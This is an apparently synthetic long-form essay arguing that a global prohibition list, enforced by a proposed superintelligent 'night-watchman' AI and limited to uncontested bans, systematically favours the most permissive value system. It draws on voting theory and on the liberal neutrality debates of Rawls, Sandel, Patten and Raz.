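# How leaving contested bans off a global prohibition list favors permissive value systems

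## What is a list limited to uncontested bans?

A prohibition list is a set of acts that one authority would prevent in every country and, in some versions, in every settlement beyond Earth. The authority, or enforcer, has no mandate to run schools, favor a religion, or interfere with any act that is not on the list. Over the past two decades, several writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed enforcers of roughly this kind. Most expect future AI systems to make some acts far more dangerous and to make worldwide enforcement feasible for the first time.

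Any proposal for a global prohibition list needs a way to decide which bans to include. Where people disagree deeply about morality, one option that seems modest and fair is to include only the bans that every major moral outlook accepts.

### One authority with a narrow job

The underlying concept is the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can block every threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or, less obviously, a moral code that had spread to everyone and that its followers enforced by favoring one another.

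Bostrom's argument for having a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. Independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race that each of them would rather avoid, or a rush into space in which rival settlers burn up resources to arrive first. A singleton could stop both, but nobody outside can correct it. When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbors can overtake or invade it, and better-run countries offer its citizens an example. A bad singleton has no neighbors, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

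A narrow mandate is meant to keep the coordination while reducing the danger. Bostrom had already allowed that a superintelligent machine might be no more than "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", almost undetectable in daily life. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited system that would keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of AI should come next.

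More recent proposals borrow from Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who popularized the night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does nothing else. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) applies the idea to world politics. The watchman would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system with abilities well beyond any human's. A leading power or coalition would build it, perhaps as the centerpiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival ASIs that could overpower it, while national police would still handle individual murders. If the watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia attacked, the watchman would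 destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, extends the scheme to other stars in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). News of an attack on a distant galaxy could take millions of years to reach the neighbors, so punishment after the fact is hopeless. The essay instead proposes putting an ASI on every probe that leaves the solar system to prevent violations on the spot. The universal code would require settlers to respect property rights, and would forbid them to destroy the universe (which exotic physics might conceivably permit) or to create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise they could govern themselves however they liked. The essay's writers would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the ASI would enforce only this narrow code. They also leave open how people would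 decide on prohibitions, so the plan still needs a selection rule.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, has a similar division of labor. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a contributor to the scenario, trustworthy AIs then take over a "sovereignty layer" while humans keep the "policy layer". Presidents and party leaders still make the day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

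### Why keep it short?

The most practical reason for a short list is that rivals might all agree to it. Neyman hopes for some version of the watchman that no powerful actor would want to prevent. *What Success Might Look Like*, another sketch of a good outcome, includes a global institution for AI risk whose powerful members disagree about how to run it but accept a minimal set of precautions.

Neyman acknowledges that this kind of agreement requires concessions. China might not sign unless the watchman had an explicit exception for an invasion of Taiwan, which Neyman would regret. He compares this to the United States Constitution, whose drafters also had to bargain over sticking points, including the slave trade. They agreed to forbid Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The compromise helped the states form a union but harmed people who had no seat at the convention.

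A second reason is fear of the enforcer, which has more to watch for with every entry on the list. It would have to monitor launch sites to enforce a ban on unlicensed probes, and audit what computers run to enforce a ban on creating suffering inside them. Forethought expects that even its short code might require a watch on every large industrial facility in a star system. It also warns that a code that is too expansive and too hard to revise could close off moral progress, while one that is too minimal would let rogue actors find a way around it.

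The remaining reason is to keep many futures open. Its best-known current statement comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought and a founder of the effective altruism movement. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) argues that humanity should aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer toward a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. He counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

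MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. Utopianism means choosing an end state and aiming for it, and he thinks its record is dismal. "Protopianism" means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, and he thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. Viatopia instead means seeking things that would help a society whatever it later decides to pursue, such as material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It also means seeking conditions that help people steer, and the first on his provisional list is preserving optionality.

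This sounds close to liberal neutrality, the ideal that the state should have no view on the moral good. MacAskill mentions that ideal in a footnote to protopianism, not to viatopia. Viatopia is more loosely connected with neutrality. He wants the concept to be useful to people with many different moral perspectives, and in *Better Futures* (2025) he suggested that many moral points of view could flourish in a viatopia. He also notes that Nozick's "meta-utopia", a world of diverse communities that people are free to leave, could be read as a proposal for viatopia. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) considers meta-utopia arguably the nearest thing to a consensus among writers on life after advanced AI.

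MacAskill's essay contains no enforcer and no prohibition list. Although every ban closes off some options, some permitted acts close them off more thoroughly, so a short list may not serve his aim as well as it seems to. Neyman, who wants to avoid locking anything in, has his watchman stop countries from claiming large parts of space early on. He compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside Earth. Those powers would not have realized how much they were giving up, and they did not represent later generations.

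In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the right institutions for the far future. They call viatopia "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could turn illiberal in practice. They make the same complaint about the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible, which MacAskill treats as one possible form of viatopia. They point out that an economy growing 3 percent a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to think for two centuries before changing radically would have to limit even modest growth. They ask whether it would also need to ban space colonization and AI development. If their worry is justified, keeping futures open could require a longer list of bans than most people would accept.

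### The rule for choosing entries

A *value system* is a moral, religious or political outlook from which people judge what to allow. A *contested ban* is a prohibition that at least one major value system rejects. The *uncontested-only rule* is that a ban joins the list only if every major value system accepts it. The *permissive default* is that the enforcer lets people do whatever is not on the list. A country might still outlaw an unlisted act at home, but it could not call on the enforcer to stop the act elsewhere.

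None of the writers above proposes exactly this combination. The permissive default comes from Forethought, and the demand for agreement comes from Neyman, who would also require a consensus of the major powers for later changes to the watchman's duties. The parties in Neyman's proposal are governments. If they were value systems instead, a religion without an army could keep a ban off the list, but a nuclear power whose objection was only strategic could not.

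*Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to the moral version. It looks for "a universal promise not to ruin the future" and suggests acts it might forbid: forcing people to live forever against their will, imposing one stagnant culture everywhere, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. Its author concedes that some of these may be less universal than they seem.

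Even a ban that nearly everyone supports can be hard to define. Settlers in *AI 2040* live under rules against slavery and torture, which nearly everyone would endorse. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter called such rules poorly defined and nowhere near sufficient. According to the scenario's supplement on space, advanced AI might have to work out their precise bounds. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a negative experience. Two people can agree that torture is wrong and still disagree about whether a given program can be tortured. Another commenter defended the minimal rules, arguing that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals between rival faiths.

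The word "major" in the definition also matters, because if any value system could block a ban, a sect that hoped for human extinction could keep plague weapons legal. Someone has to decide which value systems count as major, and that decision will probably be controversial.

### One easy case and three hard ones

A ban on releasing pandemic weapons is about as uncontested as any the list could include. Neyman names large-scale bioterrorism among the central things his watchman would prevent. The disease would kill adherents of every value system, and no major tradition needs to release one to live by its ideals. Hardly anyone would defend the release, though people would still argue over which laboratory research to ban along with it.

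Three other possible bans fail the test, or very likely would.

The first concerns digital minds, which run on computers and could be AI systems or copies of human brains. Supporters of a ban fear that a careless or cruel owner of enough hardware could cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Forethought takes this danger seriously enough to write it into its code. Others oppose a ban because they fear it would mean losing an enormous number of good lives. That loss would matter greatly to Goldstein and Salib, who favor futures with far more and far richer beings and expect many of them to be non-biological.

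Radical human enhancement means altering bodies or brains, genetically or otherwise, well beyond the present human range. Critics fear that it would damage something essential in human nature and pressure everyone else to follow. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), on the blog Crooked Timber, cites MacAskill's views on enhancement as an example of ends that offend "the conscience of many". Supporters fear that a ban would leave people to suffer avoidable illness and early death. They also fear that, in a world of very capable AIs, it would take away the "uplift" that Goldstein and Salib think could keep humans economically useful.

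The last case is the settlement of other star systems. Opponents of early settlement fear a wasteful race in which the winners keep what they seize. MacAskill warns in *How to make the future better* (2025) that even a grab for resources within the solar system could turn one country's or company's temporary lead into permanent superiority. Supporters of early settlement fear that a ban would limit civilization to a tiny fraction of the resources it could reach. Goldstein and Salib add that clear property rights and trade would manage expansion better than prohibition.

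Under the uncontested-only rule, all three bans stay off the list, each because some major value system rejects it. The test is the same for everyone and does not depend on who is right. The enforcer does not intervene, so anyone with the means may build the minds, alter the children or launch the ships. Does leaving a ban off the list treat its supporters and its opponents alike?

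## Why does the most permissive view win each contested question?

Suppose each major value system sends one delegate to a convention that will write the prohibition list, and each delegate decides which of the disputed acts to allow and which to ban. The uncontested-only rule lists only the acts that every delegate would ban, so the enforcer allows every act that at least one delegate would allow.

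Let Pᵢ be the set of acts that delegate i would allow, for each of n delegates. The uncontested-only rule permits the union of these sets, P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ. The opposite rule, the *single-objector rule*, bans an act if any delegate wants to ban it, so it permits only the intersection, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

A list that leaves out contested bans can permit more than any delegate wants. For example, one delegate might want to ban altering embryos but not copying human brains, while another might want to ban only the copying. Both bans are contested, so the list omits them and permits both practices.

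Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, has a general version of this procedure called "voting by quotas". Barberà and colleagues introduced it in 1991, and *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) analyzes it further. Each voter names a favorite set of objects, and an object is selected if enough voters name it. If the objects are bans, the uncontested-only rule sets the quota at n, so every voter must name a ban for it to be selected. This is the same as setting a quota of one for permissions, which means the rule requires consensus only for bans.

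### A worked example

Most of the disputed questions are matters of degree. Let 0 mean that the enforcer allows nothing in some area and 10 mean that it allows everything, and assume that anyone who would allow a given level would also allow everything below it. The union is then simply the highest number that any delegate wants, and the intersection is the lowest. Three delegates, A, B and C, might have these wishes (the numbers are only illustrative):

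| | Digital minds | Enhancement | Expansion into space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wants | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| B wants | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| C wants | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Uncontested-only rule | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Single-objector rule | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 6 |

On digital minds, all three delegates would ban anything above 9, so those bans go on the list. A and B would also ban everything between 5 and 9, but C objects, so everything in that range stays legal.

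Delegate C gets exactly what C wanted on digital minds, delegate A on enhancement and delegate B on expansion. A is the strictest on two questions and the most permissive on the other, so the most permissive view need not belong to one party or ideology. Each delegate finds the result too permissive on two of the three questions.

One way to measure their disappointment is to add up the distances between what each delegate wanted and what the rule produced:

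| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested-only rule | 14 | 8 | 5 | 27 |
| Single-objector rule | 4 | 10 | 13 | 27 |
| Median | 11 | 3 | 4 | 18 |

The tie at 27 is specific to these numbers, but the median's advantage holds in general. *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) gives a short proof for the equivalent problem of choosing where on a road to build something that everyone wants nearby. Moving the site away from the median resident brings it closer to at most half of the residents and takes it farther from all the others, so the total distance cannot fall.

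Someone might care more about how far the most disappointed delegate is from their wishes than about the total distance for all delegates. The best compromise on digital minds would then be 5.5, which leaves A and C each 3.5 points from their wishes. The uncontested-only rule leaves A 7 points away, twice as far, while the median leaves C 4 points away. According to *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020), no non-random rule that gives people no reason to lie can guarantee a result less than twice as bad as the best compromise. The median can also be twice as bad in some cases, but the uncontested-only rule is twice as bad whenever the delegates disagree, because it always picks one end of the range.

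### Who could exploit the rule?

Now let a fourth delegate, D, arrive wanting 10 on everything. The uncontested-only rule moves all three results to 10. D loses nothing, while the distances for A, B and C rise to 20, 14 and 11. D did not have to persuade anybody, only to get a seat. Under the median rule D would have some influence, but much less. With four delegates, any point between the middle two minimizes the total distance, and taking the halfway point would give 7, 5.5 and 7. (A newcomer who wanted 0 on everything would have the same power over the single-objector rule, in the other direction.)

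Lying is less of a problem. Suppose each delegate has a favorite point and likes results less the farther they are from it on either side. Such preferences are called "single-peaked". *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that a rule that picks the most extreme reported favorite is then strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. If C pretended to want 10 on digital minds, C would get 10 and like it less than 9. If A pretended to want 0, the result would still be 9.

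One extra seat is enough to undo a ban that everyone else supports, so the way to exploit the rule is to add delegates. C's tradition could split, and its hard-liners could apply for their own seat. Permissive groups might also grow over the centuries until they qualify as major.

A theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 offers another way to see why the most permissive view wins. It covers rules that are strategy-proof, treat all delegates alike and never pick a result when everyone would prefer another. When n delegates have single-peaked preferences on a single scale, every such rule takes the median of their votes and n − 1 imaginary "phantom" votes at fixed positions. The uncontested-only rule puts every phantom vote at 10, which allows everything. With three delegates there are two phantom votes, so the votes on digital minds become 2, 5, 9, 10 and 10, and the median is 9. With ten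 delegates there would be nine phantom votes at 10.

### Assumptions of the example

The example greatly simplifies each question by putting it on one scale. Digital minds raise separate questions about how many to create, who may own them and whether an owner may delete them. A delegate could be strict about ownership but permissive about numbers. Under the rule, the most permissive delegate on each part would prevail on that part, so the single scale probably understates the effect.

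It also counts every point equally, even though A might regard 9 on digital minds as an atrocity while C would find 2 only annoying. If A's points on that question counted three times as much as anyone else's, the lowest total would be at 2, the single-objector result; if C's did, it would be at 9. Equal weights also mean that a religion with a billion followers counts as much as one with fifty million.

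Finally, the example assumes that the enforcer catches every banned act and that nobody moves their laboratory somewhere harder to inspect. Imperfect enforcement would make any list more permissive in practice than on paper.

### From permission to action

Permitting an act does no harm until someone does it. If n actors decide independently, and each has probability p of acting, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 percent, that chance is about 65 percent with ten actors and more than 99 percent with fifty.

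This formula is central to the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* as a relative of the winner's curse in auctions. They imagine a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each agent estimates a project's value with random error and can carry it out alone, so the most optimistic estimate decides whether it happens, even if the average estimate is accurate. In their model, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With four agents, a project with a true value of −1, which nobody should undertake, has about even odds of going ahead. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one does it anyway, and the temperature drops for all twenty.

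The convention's delegates might agree on every fact and still disagree about what matters, whereas Bostrom and colleagues' agents disagree because some of them have made a mistake. The formula applies to both groups, since it needs only a probability for each member and independence between members. But the conclusion that people act *too often* requires a shared standard of what the project is worth, and the delegates may not have one.

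Independence is a strong assumption too. Ten laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities might all reach the same decision. If they always moved together, the chance that someone acts would be 10 percent, not 65. But the people able to act may also be unusually willing to. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents can't carry out a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. People whose tradition abhors digital minds, for example, will probably not build the data centers to run them.

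The curse also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a project that needs everybody. Bostrom and colleagues cite, among other examples, the veto that each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council holds. Under the uncontested-only rule, every delegate has such a veto over every ban. Suppose a ban would be good by everyone's standards, but each of ten delegates has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it and objecting. The ban then fails about 65 percent of the time. If ten actors could then perform the act, each with an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that the ban fails and someone acts is about 42 percent. With a majority vote, the ban would fail less than 1 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest majority voting as one remedy for similar reasons, since it in effect follows the median estimate and a few outliers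 do little damage.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly favor their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most colleagues with his clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, builds on this concession, which is a fair point in favor of leaving contested acts legal. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. The comparison also depends on whether anyone can repair a mistake. A misguided leak might have damaged one government's war effort, but a probe that has left for another galaxy may be impossible to recall.

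### The case for unanimity

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) make a serious argument on the other side. In *The Calculus of Consent*, they ask which voting rule a person would choose without knowing whether they would win or lose future votes. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* compares majority decisions to pollution: people who lose a vote have to live with a policy they could not prevent and get no compensation, much like people who live next to a smoking factory. Only a unanimity rule reduces the expected cost of such impositions to zero. If reaching decisions cost nothing, they argue, any rational person would choose it.

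They do not think this would leave the neighbors breathing smoke. If the smoke harms the neighbors more than a filter would cost, the town can tax the neighbors and pay the factory to install one. Both sides would be better off, so everyone could vote for the plan. If no such plan could win everyone's consent, even ignoring bargaining costs, they conclude that the externality is "only apparent and not real".

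Their argument works well in the example above. Suppose A, B and C consider the three medians as a package instead of voting on one question at a time. Moving from 9, 7 and 8 to 5, 4 and 6 would cut A's total distance from 14 to 11, B's from 8 to 3 and C's from 5 to 4. All three would gain, so they could adopt the stricter package unanimously. A, for instance, would give up some freedom of enhancement in return for tighter rules on digital minds and expansion. The permissive result therefore depends on taking the questions separately, as the uncontested-only rule does.

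This deal fails once D joins. D already has 10 on every issue and cannot gain from any package of bans, so the others would have to offer something else, such as money or territory. Once such offers are possible, delegates have a reason to exaggerate. C could claim to want 10 on digital minds and demand payment for accepting 9. And a delegate who sees the abuse of digital minds as a kind of slavery may refuse on principle to pay people to stop.

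Buchanan and Tullock accept that bargaining takes time and effort, so people would rationally choose a weaker rule for many decisions. They do not endorse the opposite extreme, in which any one member can trigger collective action. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the book, they imagine a town where anyone can order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident benefits from a repaired street but pays only part of the bill. A delegate with the power to impose bans would be in a similar position, since much of the burden would fall on other people.

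The political scientist Douglas Rae reached a different conclusion in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969) by counting the losses on both sides. A committee member can lose by supporting a proposal that fails or by opposing one that passes. Rae treated both losses as equally bad and assumed that members vote independently, with even odds of a yes or a no. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, then proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that minimizes a typical member's chance of losing. In a committee of five, members get their way 11 times in 16 under majority rule, or about 69 percent of the time. Under unanimity the figure is 17 in 32, or about 53 percent, and the only members who lose are those who wanted the proposal to pass.

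So the dispute depends on whether unwanted restriction and unwanted permission are equally bad. Moving the result on digital minds from 9 to 8 would please A and B and displease C, so 9 gives the smallest total loss only if a point of unwanted restriction is at least twice as bad as a point of unwanted permission. With n delegates, it must be at least n − 1 times as bad, or nine times with ten delegates.

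A libertarian might accept a ratio like that for some bans, but it is hard to believe for all of them, and in some cases the imbalance plausibly runs the other way. The economist Martin Weitzman studied geoengineering as a "free driver" problem, in which cooling the planet is so cheap that one worried country could do it alone. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012), he proposed requiring a supermajority of countries to approve more cooling, on the assumption that too much is worse than too little. If too much is three times as bad, the right threshold in such a model is three-quarters. Weitzman (2015) cautioned that the analysis rests on "very strong assumptions". His scheme requires broad agreement to allow the dangerous act, whereas the uncontested-only rule requires broad agreement to ban it.

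### What happens without agreement?

A unanimity rule favors whatever happens when people fail to agree, which is not always what the most permissive view would choose. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) makes this point about international negotiations. The "law", due to the political scientist Arild Underdal, holds that when all significant parties must agree, they can do no more than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. This fits the drafting of a new prohibition list well. But if a measure already exists and stays in force until everyone agrees to end it, the most enthusiastic party can keep it in place. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could veto their removal.

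The same reversal would happen at the convention if the delegates started with a list that banned everything and struck off a ban only when all of them agreed. This unanimity rule would produce the single-objector results of 2, 3 and 1. Even under the permissive default, a ban that everyone accepted at first might become very hard to remove if removal also required unanimity.

*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) shows that no voting rule can do all three of these things: let minorities block decisions, hold both options to the same standard, and declare a tie only when the votes are equal. Avoiding this kind of bias therefore means giving up one of the other two. Simple majority rule gives up the blocking power, while the uncontested-only rule keeps it but holds the options to different standards. Goodin and List think such unequal treatment requires a justification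 specific to the case, and they mention the presumption of innocence in criminal trials as a bias that most people consider justified. Whether "no ban" deserves a similar presumption is a further question.

The remaining possibility is to require unanimity both to ban something and to allow it, and accept frequent ties. Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, describes how that would have gone at an Occupy protest camp. Smokers blocked a proposed smoking ban, but nobody had proposed *allowing* smoking, which would not have won unanimous consent either. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, generalizes the problem and concludes that government by universal consent is logically impossible, because doing nothing is also a policy. If someone started copying a brain while the delegates were tied on the issue, an enforcer would have to either stop them or let them finish. Under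 the permissive default, it would let them finish.

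## Is leaving a ban off the list neutral?

Supporters of the uncontested-only rule could admit that the most permissive delegate wins every disputed question and still call the rule neutral. A referee who applies the same rules to both teams is not biased just because one team keeps winning. On this view, the rule's neutrality depends on why the delegates chose it, not on whom it pleases.

Political philosophers have long had a similar argument about whether a state can be neutral between religions and ways of life. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten distinguishes four meanings of neutrality. A policy has *neutrality of aim* if its makers are not trying to make any way of life more or less successful. It has *neutrality of justification* if their basic reason for it does not depend on judging some way of life to be better or worse. It has *neutrality of effect* if it does not, on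 balance, make any way of life more or less successful than its rivals. Patten himself proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which requires policies to accommodate every way of life equally, even if some then do better than others.

The uncontested-only rule can easily be neutral in aim. The delegates might adopt it to prevent a war, or to keep the enforcer's powers small, without wishing to help anyone build digital minds. But a delegate who wants to build them might vote for the rule for that reason.

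But a neutral aim is not enough to make a policy neutral. Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether the majority's religion is true but make it the official religion because they expect this to give the government more authority in the eyes of most citizens. Neither their aim nor their justification favors the religion as such, yet most people would call an official church clearly biased. A convention that accepts the permissive default to attract more signatures can likewise favor permissive value systems, even though its aim is neutral.

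### Why no list is neutral in effect

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished two versions of neutrality of effect. The weaker version concerns people's chances of living by the ideals they already have, and the stronger also covers how likely they are to adopt one ideal rather than another. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains this distinction and defends it against a critic.

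The uncontested-only rule fails both. Under it, a tradition that wants to copy brains has a chance of getting what it wants, but one that wants nobody anywhere to copy them has none. The tradition that favors copying could also grow by copying its existing adherents, which is faster than converting new ones.

A ban on copying would fail too, since it would favor the first tradition over the second. In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, John Rawls (2005) asked how people with irreconcilable religions and philosophies could share a just and stable society. He hoped they could agree on principles of justice without agreeing on the purpose of life, but he thought neutrality of effect was impracticable. Any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to follow and pass on than others, and no society has room for all of them. Some religions might be able to survive only by controlling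 the government and suppressing their rivals, and these would die out in a free society.

Samuel Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, agrees that laws cannot feasibly be neutral in effect, and adds that liberal freedoms unsettle secular traditions as well as religious ones. DeVries (2020) argues that government schemes to offset these unequal effects fail to respect citizens' moral equality.

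Iwasa illustrates the problem with simple arithmetic. Suppose a state is neutral only if its policy is equally far from what each person wants. If one person wants −4 of something and another wants 6, the state can be neutral by choosing 1. If a third person arrives who wants exactly 1, no choice is neutral. The convention's three delegates have the same difficulty on digital minds, since the compromise of 5.5 is much closer to B's wish than to A's or C's. Iwasa's state could make the distances almost equal by choosing 1,000, but that is far from what anyone wants, so this kind of neutrality is not always worth having.

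Uneven effects alone are therefore not a fair reason to reject the uncontested-only rule. Rawls thought it better to ask whether those effects are unjust to the people who lose out. A liberal society would be unjustly biased if, for example, only individualistic ways of life could survive in it and the conditions that led to this were themselves unjust.

Raz argued that staying out of a dispute is neutral only relative to some baseline. His argument is a reply to defenders of the rule who might say that an enforcer who stays out has no effects to answer for. In his example, Uruguay has no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but could supply something useful that only one side lacks. If withholding it counts as hindering that side, Uruguay must send it to stay neutral, but on the ordinary understanding of neutrality, sending it would be a breach. Raz saw no rational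 way to choose between such baselines.

Wojciech Sadurski, whom Iwasa is answering, thought the two sides' reasonable expectations could settle the matter, since neither had counted on help from Uruguay. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations depend on people's assumptions. The objection seems especially strong for a global enforcer, because nobody has lived under one and formed expectations about what it will leave alone.

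Even where the baseline is clear, a neutral choice may be unfair. Raz borrowed an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two quarreling children each ask their father for support, and he knows that if he refuses to intervene, the older and stronger child will win. He may be neutral, but the younger child has reason to complain. In a dispute over digital minds, the people who own the computers are like the older child because they would win if no one intervened.

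### Equal permission

Neutrality of treatment seems to fit the rule better. Patten describes a town that opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball but few want to play cricket, so the cricketers may never have enough players for a game. The town has still treated them equally, because both groups have the same right to book the field. The permissive default seems to work the same way, since anyone may build digital minds, enhance their children or launch probes, and anyone may decline.

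However, the cricketers do not object to softball. Suppose a third group believes the field is a burial ground where nobody should play. Its members can book the field too, but that right is useless to them, and pointing it out would not make them feel equally accommodated. Contested bans usually have supporters like these, who care mainly about what other people do.

Patten has a principled reason for giving some wishes of this kind less weight. He bases neutrality on a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning people's chance to pursue the way of life they actually hold. In his view, the state owes no neutrality to ways of life that are hostile to other people's self-determination. It has a weighty reason to be neutral toward the rest, though other considerations can sometimes override it.

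Patten does not discuss digital minds, and we would need to know what they are before we could use his principle to decide whom to exclude. If they are only software, people who want to ban them everywhere are interfering with the owners' self-determination, but if they are persons, the owners may be the ones denying self-determination to others.

### Sandel's objection

The same difficulty affects neutrality of justification, probably the kind supporters of the rule care about most. They can offer reasons that people of many faiths share, such as peace and fear of a powerful enforcer. None of these reasons presupposes that a digital mind can or cannot suffer. But for the justification to be neutral, they must also be sufficient reasons for leaving a ban off the list whether or not digital minds can suffer.

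In *Political Liberalism*, his review of Rawls's book of the same name, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (1994) argues that reasons like these are not always sufficient. Rawls wanted citizens to "bracket", or set aside, their deepest moral and religious convictions when settling basic political questions, so that they could cooperate on terms of mutual respect. Sandel grants that such cooperation is important, but asks why it should always outweigh any competing claim from a moral or religious doctrine.

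Rawls took care not to answer that none of the bracketed doctrines is true, because he wanted believers to be able to accept his theory. But if some of the doctrines might be true, Sandel continues, one of them might identify a wrong so serious that it outweighs the value of cooperation.

Sandel rejects another possible answer, that politics and private morality cannot conflict because they deal with different subjects. He points out that Rawls himself said political values *normally outweigh* the values that conflict with them, which Rawls would not have needed to say if conflicts never occurred. Sandel concludes that whether it is reasonable to set aside a dispute over a grave moral question depends partly on which side is right.

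Sandel's first case is abortion. Many liberals say the government should take no position on when human life begins and should leave the decision to each woman. But if the Catholic Church is right that abortion is morally equivalent to murder, liberals would have to explain why toleration and women's equality should prevail even when abortion causes some 1.5 million deaths a year, Sandel's figure for the United States in 1994. The more confident people are that a fetus differs morally from a baby, the more reasonable it is for them to set the question aside. Sandel supports abortion rights and thinks that defenders can show the difference, but he argues that they have to show it and cannot claim to be neutral about it.

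The second case is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, the Illinois senator whose seat Lincoln wanted. Americans disagreed bitterly about slavery, and Douglas argued that national policy should be neutral. Under his doctrine of "popular sovereignty", the settlers of each territory would decide whether to allow slavery. He said he did not care whether they voted it up or down, and that putting federal power behind either side would risk civil war.

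Lincoln was not an abolitionist, but he wanted the government to treat slavery as a wrong and keep it out of the territories. He replied to Douglas that indifference made sense only for someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery. A community might have a right to hold slaves if slavery was not wrong, but if it was, Douglas "cannot say people have a right to do wrong". Douglas's policy was supposed to avoid the question of whether slavery was wrong, but it was therefore plausible only if the answer was no.

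Sandel notes that supporters of abortion rights leave the choice to individuals, whereas Douglas left the choice about slavery to territories. The permissive default can do either, because it leaves unlisted acts to national law and, where no national law covers them, to individuals.

### Rawls's reply

Rawls answered in his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that he saw no reason why his theory could not side with Lincoln. He argued that any reasonable political conception of justice includes equal basic liberties, and that rejecting slavery is a clear case of securing them.

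Sandel had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that a liberal could appeal to the equality that modern American political culture accepts, but that this would not have helped in 1858, when the Constitution accommodated slavery and the Supreme Court had ruled that African Americans were not citizens. Rawls rejected the idea that justice depends on a country's existing institutions and insisted that political principles are themselves moral principles.

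I think this is a good defense of Rawls, but it doesn't work for the uncontested-only rule. Rawls could side with Lincoln because he sought agreement only among *reasonable* doctrines, and he considered Douglas's position unreasonable. The uncontested-only rule requires agreement among all *major* value systems. In 1858, defenders of slavery governed about half the states in the Union, so they would surely have been represented at the convention, and the ban would have stayed off the list. The delegates could exclude unreasonable value systems, but only by first making the kind of moral judgment that the rule was supposed to let them avoid.

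Rawls's remarks on abortion are less helpful. He wrote that Catholics who lose a vote on it can keep arguing for a ban, and that "they need not themselves exercise the right to abortion." This would reassure people who feared the government might make them take part, but it does little for people whose concern is the fetus.

### Nagel's answer

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a fuller defense of liberal restraint in *Progressive but Not Liberal*, a 2006 essay on Sandel in The New York Review of Books. He argued that a state forces its laws on every citizen and claims to act in the name of them all. If members of a religious majority use that power to impose their faith, they treat the minority in a way they could not accept as legitimate if they were the minority. Equal respect for fellow citizens therefore gives them a reason to hold back, even if their religion is true.

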